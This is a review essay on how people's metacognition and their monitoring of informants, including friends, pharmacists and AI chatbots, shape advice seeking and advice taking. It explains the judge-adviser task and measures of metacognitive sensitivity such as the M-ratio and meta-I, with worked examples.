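# How metacognition and epistemic monitoring shape people's use of information from AI and human informants

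## The two judgments behind trust in an informant

Anyone who learns by asking has to judge both how much they already know and how much the source knows. Psychologists have mostly studied these judgments separately. Research on metacognition examines how people judge their own knowledge, while research on advice and trust examines how they judge other people and, more recently, machines. Whether skill at one judgment helps with the other is a fairly open question.

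A woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a headache and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen. A friend tells her he does it all the time. A pharmacist asks which tablets she is on, then advises against it. A chatbot gives her four clear paragraphs of advice that falls somewhere between the two. To use these answers, she has to judge both whether she already knows the answer and whether each source does. If she read the leaflet last week and remembers it well, she may not need help, but if she only half remembers it, she should be ready to change her mind. The friend knows about his own body, while the pharmacist has training and asked a relevant question. The chatbot is harder to judge because its answer might read much the same if it were wrong.

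Her three sources are ordinary. In a 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, 32% of US adults had used AI for health information and advice in the past year, while 80% had asked doctors and 68% had used search engines. Monthly use of AI for health information reached 29% in a poll that KFF (2026) published in June, up from 17% two years earlier. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*), although a wrong answer can also feel helpful.

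The friend, the pharmacist and the chatbot are all informants, meaning people or systems whose statements someone uses as a source of information. (Experimenters who study advice call them advisers.) The woman's judgment of her own memory is part of metacognition, which covers both judging one's own knowledge and acting on that judgment. The standard account, from Nelson and Narens (1990) in *Metamemory*, splits the mind's work into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level starting, continuing or stopping an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The woman is monitoring when she notices that her memory of the leaflet is hazy, and exercising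 control when she decides to ring the pharmacist because of it.

Inaccurate monitoring can lead to poor control. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test, but they stopped too early and recalled only 49% of the items. For this reason, Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as imperfect measurements and compare them with performance. They also found that different monitoring judgments correlate only weakly with one another, so metacognitive ability probably has several components.

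Epistemic monitoring is keeping track of what an informant knows, how sure it is and how reliable it is, much as metacognition does for one's own knowledge. People have less evidence for judging an informant than for judging themselves. The woman has some access to her own partial memories, but she can judge the pharmacist only by the white coat, the follow-up question and how earlier advice turned out.

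### Trust and reliance

People's trust in an informant often doesn't predict what they will do with its answers, as Lee and See (2004) explain in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help with one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person follows the informant. Factors such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time affect whether trust leads to reliance.

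*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students that include an example of trust without reliance and an example of reliance without trust. One student trusted the teaching assistants' knowledge of the field but avoided asking them so as not to bother them. Another thought AI was terrible at maths but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Eight people's accounts of their own habits can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

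Larger samples suggest that the link is real but weak. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected correlations between how much people trusted an automated system and how much they depended on it. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71 and averaged .15, which means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The later journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), adds that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. The link was stronger in a recent experiment with AI advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where self-reported trust correlated at .425 with following the advice, but trust still accounted for only about 18% of the variation. The more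 trusting participants also made somewhat less use of the evidence behind the advice (a correlation of −.29), which is worrying if that evidence was their best way to catch a mistake.

Some of the remaining variation comes from the other judgment, people's confidence in themselves. In a simulated warehouse task, Patton found that people used the automation more when their trust in it was high and their self-confidence was low. Their use depended on the difference between the two. Someone who trusts a chatbot but trusts their own memory more may reasonably choose not to use the chatbot.

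Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people and found that trust in online health information varied little from one type of source to another. Yet only 30 of the 63 chatbot users had followed a chatbot's advice, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The chatbot users also cross-checked less (12 of 63), so their lower rate of following advice may not reflect caution.

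The goal should therefore be calibrated trust, rather than simply more or less trust. Calibrated trust rises and falls with actual reliability, both from one informant to another and from one answer to the next. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In their example of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also describe poor resolution, in which large differences in systems' capabilities produce only small differences in trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may also trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without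 having assessed its advice. Researchers have to look at single decisions to find out whether reliance is appropriate.

### The judge-adviser task

The usual way to do that is the judge-adviser task, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), one question was what year the Suez Canal opened. The sample screen shows a first estimate of 1905, an estimate of 1830 from "advisor K", and a prompt for a final estimate.

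When the answers are numbers, a simple ratio measures how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone first answers 100, the adviser says 140, and the person's final answer is 112. The person has moved 12 of the 40 units toward the adviser's answer, so the weight of advice is 12/40 = 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between the two answers.

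The ratio is undefined when the adviser agrees with the first answer, and it is hard to interpret when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. In Yaniv's first study, more than 95% of final answers did neither. The ratio also doesn't apply to choices between options, such as whether to take the ibuprofen. For those, researchers can count how often people who first disagree with the advice switch to it, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls the switch rate.

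More importantly, a weight of 0.30 can only be judged against the correct answer. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so someone who first guessed 1905 and was advised 1830 would need to give the advice a weight of 36/75, or 0.48, to reach the correct year. Yaniv did this calculation for every answer that his 30 students gave to 15 questions about historical dates. The best weight averaged 0.44, and the students' actual weight averaged 0.27. They had good reason to move further toward the advice, because their advisers were students like themselves and slightly more accurate, and the experimenter paid a bonus for accurate final answers.

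The small moves still reduced the average error from about 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice 0.17 more weight every time would have produced an extra gain of only 3 to 6%, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. Correcting even a large error in how people weight advice may therefore improve accuracy only slightly, at least for estimates of this kind.

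### Why people stay close to their first answer

Yaniv's result is typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023) combines 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. This description was the only factor that independently affected the overall weight people gave to advice. Age, gender and cultural individualism had no detectable effect.

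Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this pattern egocentric discounting, in which people favour their own view and give advice less weight than its quality warrants. To calculate the warranted weight, suppose that the judge and the adviser both make unbiased guesses with independent errors, and that the variances of those errors (the average squared miss) are J for the judge and A for the adviser. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the final answer has an error variance of (1 − w)²J + w²A, which is smallest when w = J / (J + A). For two equally accurate guessers, the best weight is 0.5, and the combined answer has half the error variance of either guess alone. The 37% weight that people gave to neutral advisers is therefore too low, provided that the advisers were as accurate as the people they advised.

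By the same formula, the best weight is 0.8 when an adviser's typical error is half the judge's and 0.2 when it is twice the judge's. With differences of that size, 48% would be far too little for the good adviser and 32% too much for the poor one. The meta-analysis doesn't establish how large the real differences were, so this is only an illustration. But a spread of 16 percentage points between the advisers who sounded worst and best looks like the poor resolution that Lee and See describe. Real cases are also messier than the formula. For example, a friend who read the same wrong web page as the judge adds nothing. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* draws on a model by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick in which the best strategy depends on how much the two people differ in ability, whether the judge can detect the difference, and how much information they share.

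According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but mostly can't see their adviser's reasons, so their own view seems better supported. This fits his finding that students who knew more gave advice a weight of 0.20, while those who knew less gave it 0.33, since people who know less have fewer reasons to recall. The difference also suggests that the students had some sense of how much they knew.

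Unequal access to reasons is probably an incomplete explanation for why people discount advice. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants tended to average two other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. The experimenters tested unequal access to reasons against the idea that people believe they are better judges, and neither adequately accounted for the results. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but argues that discounting is a reasonable habit they bring from a world in which too much trust can end very badly. Salesmen, for example, often have a motive to mislead that laboratory advisers rarely have. This argument seems plausible,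 but the habit can still lead someone to discount good advice, such as a competent pharmacist's.

### Three claims to test

If using informants well takes two judgments, we might expect people with better metacognition to do it better. That expectation combines three claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

One claim is that better metacognition leads people to ask for advice at the right moments. Someone who can tell how firm their knowledge is should ask only when it is shaky. The usual judge-adviser task can't test this, because participants receive advice whether or not they want it. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 articles and found that 69% dealt with how people use advice and only 29% with how they come to seek or give it. Much of the work on seeking advice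 comes from surveys of managers, which don't measure metacognition in the way a laboratory can.

Another claim is that better metacognition leads people to weigh answers by their reliability. Evidence for this would have to show that people give advice more weight when the informant is more likely to be right than they are, and less weight when the informant is less likely to be right. A high average weight is not enough, because a person who always moves halfway toward the advice ignores its reliability. Self-knowledge could help people judge their own chance of being right, but it is much less obvious that it would help them recognize when a confident friend is wrong. Yaniv's first study can't settle the matter, because its advisers were identified only by letters and changed with every question.

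Finally, better metacognition might lead people to ask better questions, because someone who knows exactly what they don't know can ask about it directly. For example, "Can I take ibuprofen for three days if I'm on ramipril?" gives the informant important details that they would have to guess if asked only "Can I take ibuprofen?" The judge-adviser task gives participants no chance to use this skill because the experimenter writes all the questions.

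These claims may not all hold for conversational AI, meaning systems built on large language models that answer questions in dialogue. Asking an AI takes almost no effort, and the students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed liked being able to ask without anyone judging them, so hesitation about asking may depend less on self-knowledge and more on habit. Reputation may also work differently. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation is probably easier to lose than to gain. A pharmacist earns a reputation within one field, whereas a chatbot answers questions about drugs, tax and Roman history in the same voice, and its record on one subject may be a poor guide to its reliability on another.

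## How metacognitive ability is measured

All three claims are about people with better metacognition, so testing the claims requires a way to measure metacognition. Counting correct answers doesn't measure it, because someone can know a lot and still have little idea which of their answers are wrong.

Suppose Maya and Ben each answer ten quiz questions and say how likely each answer is to be right. Both get seven right, so both have a first-order accuracy of 70%. Maya gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. Her confidence averages 78%, so she is overconfident by eight percentage points. Ben says 70% every time, which makes him perfectly calibrated on average. However, Maya has perfect metacognitive sensitivity, because her ratings separate all her right answers from her wrong ones. Ben has none, because his ratings can't be used to find his three mistakes.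 Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, describes a weather forecaster much like Ben, who gives the average chance of rain every day of the year and is well calibrated but useless.

Sensitivity becomes useful once Maya and Ben can ask someone to check their answers. If both check any answer they are less than 60% sure of, Maya checks only her three mistakes and Ben checks nothing. With a cut-off of 80%, Maya still checks only her mistakes, while Ben checks all ten answers. Maya's overconfidence does no harm at either cut-off, but it would at 50%, where she would miss all three mistakes.

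### Comparing confidence with correctness

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, combines calibration and sensitivity. To compute it, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract the stated probability, square the result and average over all the answers. Lower scores are better. Maya scores 0.082 and Ben 0.21. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to split the score:

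Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

The outcome variance depends only on accuracy, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both people. Resolution, which is how much a person's accuracy varies between confidence levels, is 0.21 for Maya and zero for Ben. Calibration error is 0.082 for Maya and zero for Ben. Maya's error is larger than it would be if she were overconfident by eight points on every answer. She was underconfident in her 90% answers, which were all right, and overconfident in her 50% answers, which were all wrong, so the two partly cancel in her average.

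Most research on metacognition tries to measure sensitivity separately. Real people's confidence rarely follows a pattern as clear as Maya's or Ben's. Chloe, for example, also gets seven right, but she only says "sure" or "unsure". She is sure of five of her right answers and one of her wrong ones.

The simplest measure is the correlation between confidence and correctness. With "right" and "sure" coded as 1, and "wrong" and "unsure" as 0, this correlation (known as phi) is 0.36 for Chloe, 1 for Maya, and undefined for Ben because his ratings never vary. With a longer rating scale, this correlation treats the steps as equal in size. A rank correlation called gamma uses only their order. Chloe's seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. She was surer of the right answer in 10 pairs, surer of the wrong one in 2, and equally sure of both in 9. Gamma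 ignores these ties, so hers is (10 − 2)/(10 + 2) = 0.67.

Fleming and Lau object that both correlations depend on how freely someone gives high ratings. A shy person who rates nearly everything low may look insensitive even if they know which of their answers are right. Fleming and Lau prefer the area under the type 2 curve, where "type 2" refers to confidence in an answer and "type 1" to the answer itself. To draw the curve, researchers move a cut-off along the confidence scale and plot the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chloe's area is (10 + 4.5)/21 = 0.69, Maya's is 1, and Ben's is 0.5, which is what someone would get by choosing ratings at random.

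This measure makes no assumption about the shape of the noise in people's judgments. In theory, overall confidence doesn't affect it, but in practice it seems to. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) recoded people's ratings to make them look more or less confident, and the area rose with confidence by about half a standard deviation.

### Why accuracy gets in the way

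First-order accuracy causes a bigger problem, because a person's sensitivity depends on how well they do on the task, even if their skill at judging themselves stays the same. If Chloe took a two-option quiz in a language she couldn't read, she would get about half the answers right by luck, and she couldn't tell which half, however well she knew herself. On an easier quiz she would recognise some answers at once, and her confidence would help distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones.

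Rahnev measured the size of this effect in three existing data sets in which people made simple visual judgments of varying difficulty. Scores on five uncorrected measures, including the correlations and the area under the curve, rose by 1.3 to 3.0 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions, which is very large by the standards of psychology. Uncorrected sensitivity scores therefore largely reflect how well people perform the task itself.

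Metacognitive efficiency is meant to correct for this, and the most common way to calculate it uses signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each question gives a person noisy evidence. In a two-option task, the evidence follows one bell curve when the first option is correct and another, equally wide, when the second is. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). Someone who is guessing has a d′ of 0, and someone who gets 70% right without favouring either option has a d′ of 1.05.

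An ideal rater would base their confidence on the same evidence as their answer, and would be surer the further the evidence lay from the midpoint between the curves. That person's d′ therefore determines how well their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ reverses the calculation. Researchers take someone's actual confidence ratings and work out what d′ an ideal rater would need to produce them. They then divide:

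M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If someone has a d′ of 1.05 and a meta-d′ of 0.74, their M-ratio is about 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence lost between the answer and the confidence rating. Rahnev warns against automatically interpreting the ratio this way, because other factors, such as mixing easy and hard questions, can also change it.

The correction works fairly well. In Rahnev's comparison, the M-ratio fell by only about 0.2 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions, so it slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it did worse, with a fall of about 0.6 standard deviations. But Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 people and found that no current measure was fully independent of first-order performance. The M-ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is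 close to zero, because it divides by d′. Rahnev recommends tasks on which people get more than about 69% right.

The underlying model is also in doubt. At a 2026 symposium where Meyen, Göppert and Franz presented *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, Manuel Rausch compared it with nine other models on 13 data sets, and the organisers' summary describes the model's results as unsatisfactory. Its bell curves may suit judgments about which box contains more dots, but they fit general knowledge less well, because people often either know the answer or don't. The questions people ask friends and chatbots are closer to general knowledge.

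### Measuring confidence as information

Dayan proposed a measure called meta-I that doesn't assume bell curves. It is the amount by which someone's confidence reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about whether they are right:

meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the chance of being right is p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Someone who knows only that Chloe gets 70% of her answers right has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each one. When she is sure, she is right five times out of six, which leaves 0.65 bits. When she is unsure, she is right half the time, which leaves 1 bit. She is sure of six answers and unsure of four, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.79 bits, and her meta-I is 0.88 − 0.79 = 0.09 bits. Maya's ratings remove all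 0.88 bits, and Ben's remove none.

Meta-I also has weaknesses. Estimates from small samples are biased, and ten answers are far too few for a real study. The score also doesn't depend on what the confidence labels mean. Dayan points out that someone who reported high confidence whenever they were probably wrong would score as well as someone who reported it whenever they were probably right. A researcher with the answer key could decode such ratings, but a friend who took them at face value would be misled.

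Accuracy affects meta-I too. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) calculated the range of values it can take at each level of accuracy. With 70% accuracy on a two-option task, the maximum is 0.28 bits, which someone reaches by knowing 40% of the answers for certain and guessing the rest. (The calculation assumes that people switch to the other option when they think their answer is probably wrong. Maya exceeds the maximum only because she keeps answers that are probably wrong according to her own ratings.) Meyen and colleagues divide meta-I by its maximum to get a score from 0 to 1, called relative metainformation.

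A person's metacognitive ability can look very different depending on the measure used. One invented participant has an M-ratio of 1.8, a meta-I 2.5 times that of an ideal signal-detection rater with the same accuracy, and a relative metainformation of 0.50. The first two figures make the participant look exceptional, but the third is only halfway up its possible range.

The same paper gives a good reason to care about an informant's sensitivity. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time, make independent mistakes and give calibrated confidence ratings. If each is equally confident in every answer, the best way to combine their answers is right 78% of the time. If each either knows the answer or knows that they are guessing, it is right 89% of the time. This is a mathematical result about ideal groups, and real people share mistakes and combine opinions badly. Still, two informants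 with the same accuracy can be quite different in usefulness to someone who takes their confidence into account. The calculations work for any informant that attaches confidence to its answers, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applies several of them to AI systems.

### Whether the scores are reliable

Rahnev compared 17 measures using six data sets. To check that each measure picks up metacognition at all, he corrupted a few of the confidence ratings, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as they should. In one data set, corrupting 2% of the ratings lowered average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

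Measures of metacognitive ability are much more reliable within a day than between days. When Rahnev scored odd-numbered and even-numbered trials from the same day separately, the two scores agreed well if he used at least 100 trials (an average correlation of 0.86), but the average was only 0.42 with 50 trials. Between days, the reliability of the M-ratio, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400. Some uncorrected measures did better, but Rahnev suspects this is because they partly measure accuracy, which is fairly stable. Average confidence was the most stable, with a reliability above 0.86 however many trials he used.

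The between-day figures come from a single data set of 70 people judging whether a display contained more Xs or Os, so they need replicating. If they are roughly right, studies of how metacognition relates to trust need large samples. Suppose the true correlation between metacognitive efficiency and well-placed trust is 0.30. Even if trust were measured perfectly, an M-ratio with a reliability of 0.42 would reduce the observed correlation to 0.30 × √0.42, or about 0.19. Detecting a correlation that small takes more than 200 people, each completing 400 trials. Smaller studies that find no link between metacognition and trust are therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

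Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default, since no other measure was clearly better, and suggests using several measures together. His comparison didn't include meta-I or related measures. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen plan to run the same tests on them.

### Whether metacognitive ability is one trait

Researchers who measure metacognition on one task and trust on another assume that metacognitive ability carries over between tasks. For example, they might assume that someone who is good at judging their memory for faces is also good at judging their knowledge of medicines.

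The evidence that metacognitive ability is general across tasks is mixed, partly because of measurement problems. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, warn that uncorrected measures can create false correlations between tasks. A child who is good at both spelling and arithmetic will tend to have informative confidence in both, just because accuracy makes confidence more informative. This may have affected the results cited in *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* (2026), a correlation of 0.42 between monitoring in arithmetic and in spelling at ages eight to nine, and none in younger children.

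*Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* (2022) found that metacognitive ability on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.40 with metacognitive ability on a recognition-memory test, with a wide interval of 0.20 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.40 would mean that the two abilities share about 16% of their variation. Accuracy is a less likely explanation for this result, because metacognitive ability on the general-knowledge test didn't correlate detectably with accuracy on either test.

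A correlation of 0.40 might understate how general the ability is. If two tests taken on different days each had a reliability of 0.42, even a perfectly general ability would produce a correlation of only 0.42 between them. So low correlations between tasks can't show that metacognition is specific to each task, but they do mean that a person's score on one task is a poor guide to their score on another.

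People's overall confidence seems to generalise across tasks better than their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. According to *Non-Cognitive Predictors* (2025), confidence ratings from different cognitive tests tend to form a strong common factor, much as intelligence test scores do. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, Double (2025) gave people a task about dots and a set of reasoning puzzles. Average confidence correlated at 0.31 across the two tasks, compared with 0.13 for gamma and 0.15 for the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. Fewer than 90 people rated their confidence on both tasks, so the true values of the two smaller correlations could easily be zero or moderately positive. There is probably some general metacognitive ability, but it would be risky to predict how someone will handle medical advice from their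 metacognitive performance on a dot task.

### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Education researchers often ask people how good their metacognition is, which is faster than collecting hundreds of confidence ratings from each person. However, people need good metacognition to answer accurately.

Double tested this with a new eight-item questionnaire, containing statements such as "I know when I am performing well". The questionnaire met the usual standards for internal consistency. The 179 participants had done the dots task and the puzzles about four weeks before filling it in. Those who rated their own monitoring more highly did slightly worse on several behavioural measures. Total questionnaire scores correlated at −0.15 with gamma on the dots task and −0.23 with gamma on the puzzles. The correlations with meta-d′ and the M-ratio were also negative, but too small to distinguish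 from zero. Questionnaire scores did predict confidence on the dots task, with a correlation of 0.30.

Double concludes that people's reports of their own monitoring are "reliably false". That seems too strong for the efficiency scores, where it is safer to conclude that the questionnaire was uninformative. The questionnaire also covered people's general habits, whereas the behavioural scores came from two rather artificial tasks. Still, Double cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies by Craig and colleagues in which questionnaires and behavioural measures were only weakly related. They correlated at 0.22, so they shared about 5% of their variation. That analysis included a broad range of behavioural measures, such as thinking aloud, and many individual studies found no correlation.

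Asking people for one overall estimate of their performance isn't much better, because a single rating can't separate poor sensitivity from a general reluctance to give oneself a low mark. Fleming and Lau discuss Justin Kruger and David Dunning's finding that the worst performers on a test overestimate themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning concluded that incompetent people lack the ability to recognise their incompetence, but reluctance to give oneself a low mark could also produce this pattern. Sensitivity also falls as accuracy falls, so poor performers would judge themselves less well even if their metacognitive efficiency were normal.

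### What a study of trust has to measure

To link metacognition to trust, researchers therefore need to record people's confidence in each answer before they show them any advice, along with whether each answer was right. The judge-adviser task already collects a first answer, so adding a confidence rating is easy. However, the M-ratio, like most of the other measures, works only for choices between two options, while the weight of advice requires numerical estimates. Researchers who want to use both may have to ask two kinds of question.

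Studies of metacognition and trust have to separate metacognitive efficiency from accuracy and overall confidence, since the latter two can each affect trust on their own. People who know more need less advice, and they also score higher on measures of metacognitive sensitivity that aren't corrected for accuracy. A study using such a measure could find that people with "better metacognition" take less advice, even if metacognition had no effect on their choices. Similarly, a questionnaire about self-awareness might predict resistance to advice because its scores reflect confidence.

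To test for calibrated trust, the study also needs an informant that is right on some questions and wrong on others, and participants need some way to tell which answers are right. The questions should come from the same subject area as the metacognition test, because it is uncertain whether metacognitive ability in one area carries over to another.

Measuring metacognitive ability takes many answers. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person for comparing individuals, but the students in Yaniv's study answered 15 questions each.

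## How uncertainty about one's own knowledge leads people to ask

Asking has a drawback, even if only a minute's delay or the embarrassment of not knowing. It is worthwhile if the informant is likely enough to improve on the answer a person would have given alone. People rarely know their own chance of being right, so they have to rely on how sure they feel.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose that a right answer to a two-option question earns 10 points, a wrong answer earns nothing, and asking an adviser costs 1 point. Someone who is 60% sure of their answer can expect 6 points if they keep it. If they believe the adviser is right 80% of the time, they can expect 8 points by following the advice, or 7 after paying for it. Asking therefore gains them 1 point. In general:

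gain from asking = prize × (adviser's accuracy − own accuracy) − cost

With these numbers, asking is worthwhile whenever a person's own chance of being right is below 70%. The formula assumes that the person will follow the advice, since someone who would keep their first answer regardless gains nothing by asking. It also assumes that the adviser gives only an answer, with no indication of confidence.

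Someone who is also right 60% of the time but feels 75% sure expects 7.5 points from their own answer and 7 from asking. So they don't ask, and on average they earn one point less than if they had.

Overconfidence makes people ask too seldom, while poor sensitivity to what they know makes them ask about the wrong things. Suppose a quiz awards 10 points for each right answer and deducts 1 point each time a person asks for advice. The person gets 95% of the 50 easy questions right and 55% of the 50 hard ones, and the adviser gets 80% of both right. If the person can tell the two kinds apart, they ask only about the hard ones, gain an average of 1.5 points on each, and end up 75 points better off than if they had never asked. If they felt 75% certain of their answers to the hard questions, they would never ask and would gain nothing. At 65%, they would still ask about all the hard questions,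 so the overconfidence would do no harm. If they can't tell the questions apart and ask about 50 at random, they gain 1.5 points on each hard question but lose 2.5 on each easy one, because they give up a point for advice that is worse than their own answer and then follow it. On average, they end up 25 points worse off than if they had never asked.

The evidence that overconfident people ask too seldom is thin. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* (2024) predicts that overconfidence should lead to too little searching and underconfidence to wasteful searching, but notes that little research had tested either prediction directly. *Thinking without knowing* (2023) reviews surveys and experiments in which people who feel knowledgeable search less. For example, consumers who thought they knew more were less likely to use a website about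 buying a home. But people who feel knowledgeable often are, in which case searching less may be sensible.

*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), an experiment on diagnosing diseases, partly separates the effect of actual knowledge from the effect of feeling that one knows enough. People in its short-knowledge condition sought further information less often than people with no knowledge (by 15 percentage points) and people in the long-knowledge condition (by 22 points). If actual knowledge stopped people from searching, the long-knowledge group should have searched least. Instead, a little knowledge seems to have made people feel that they needed no more.

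### Confidence or difficulty

People are less confident on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. When people ask for help with hard questions, an experimenter therefore can't tell whether they are responding to a feeling of uncertainty or to the difficulty itself.

In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), people made judgments about colours and could then choose to see them again. They were more likely to look again when they were less confident, and once the analysis included confidence, neither accuracy nor response time significantly predicted that choice. An earlier study by the same group compared weak evidence with variable evidence, adjusting the two so that people were equally accurate. Variable evidence made people less confident, and they looked for more information before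 answering. This result held with 20 participants and again with 50.

Asking someone is different from looking again. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, 2021), 24 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence. In half the blocks, they could then ask for a virtual adviser's opinion. As in the example above, a right answer was worth 10 points more than a wrong one, and advice cost 1 point. The adviser was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the participant, so someone who asked at random and always followed the advice would have gained nothing on average. Participants could profit only by asking when their own answers were especially doubtful.

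In a study by Pescetelli and colleagues, people mostly asked when they were unsure. They asked on about 80% of questions at the lowest levels of confidence and on none at the highest. Confidence predicted whether they asked, and question difficulty did not detectably improve that prediction. People also asked more often on questions where the calculated expected gain from asking was higher. But the researchers never varied the cost of asking, so the experiment can't show whether people take it into account.

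Some people asked for advice on 1% of questions and others on 79%, even though the experimenters had matched their accuracy and the quality of the advice they received. Average confidence didn't explain the difference, but people who asked more often also changed their minds more often when free advice contradicted them (a correlation of 0.66). They may have valued advice more, or people who expect to ignore advice may see no reason to buy it.

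Participants changed their minds in only 32% of the cases where free advice contradicted them. Across all the advice they received, they changed their minds on 54% of the quarter of answers they were least confident in, but on only 11% of the quarter they were most confident in. Confidence therefore affects both whether people ask an informant and whether they listen to the answer, so an overconfident person who does ask may still learn little.

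### Asking in order to test the informant

The formula covers only requests meant to improve the present answer, but people can also ask in order to test a source. The woman with high blood pressure might ask a chatbot about a drug she knows well to find out whether the chatbot gives good answers. For that purpose, she should ask when she is already sure of the answer.

In Carlebach's (2020) *On the uses of confidence judgements to guide behaviour*, participants judged boxes of dots and, after each judgment, chose between an adviser's opinion and a longer look at the dots. In one experiment, with 25 people in the analysis, the advisers ranged from 50% to 100% accurate. Participants didn't know which adviser was which and received no feedback on individual answers. They chose advice most often when they were most confident, mainly in the first half of each block, while they were still getting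 to know the adviser. They also came to ask the better advisers more often, so they were learning something about them. Carlebach had expected requests to rise at low confidence too, but they didn't.

Participants who were already sure may have chosen advice partly because a longer look would have been of little use to them. Carlebach's next experiment makes it less likely that this explains the whole result. She told half of 50 participants how accurate each adviser was, and gave both halves the same choice. The uninformed group again asked for advice most often when they were most confident. The informed group tended to ask less as their confidence rose, although this trend was only just statistically significant.

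Low confidence leads people to ask mainly when they already have an idea of how good the informant is. With a stranger, they may instead ask about things they already know, to check the stranger's answers. A researcher might mistake this for poor metacognition.

### Infants and young children

Children seem to ask for help when unsure well before they can talk about being unsure. By 12 months, infants who are uncertain about a new object look for information from adults who seem knowledgeable, according to the review in *Pre‐Decisional Information Search in 2‐ to 4‐Year‐Olds* (2025). At 20 months, they ask for help when they don't know where a toy is hidden. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* cites this finding as a sign that sensitivity to uncertainty may be separate from the ability to report it.

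*Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012) adapted a test designed for monkeys. Children of about four and a half sorted presents for two mice, blue ones for the boy and pink ones for the girl. The presents came in 20 shades, and a child who couldn't decide could hand one to a helper, who always delivered it correctly. The 17 children in the analysis used the helper most for the shades in the middle, where they made the most mistakes. They asked for help across roughly the middle third of the range rather than only on the hardest shades, but they had little reason to be more selective, because asking carried no penalty and they got their stickers regardless of how they did.

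How much self-knowledge this takes is debatable. A child could learn that purplish presents go to the helper, just as blue ones go to the boy, without noticing any feeling of doubt. Researchers debate the same question about monkeys.

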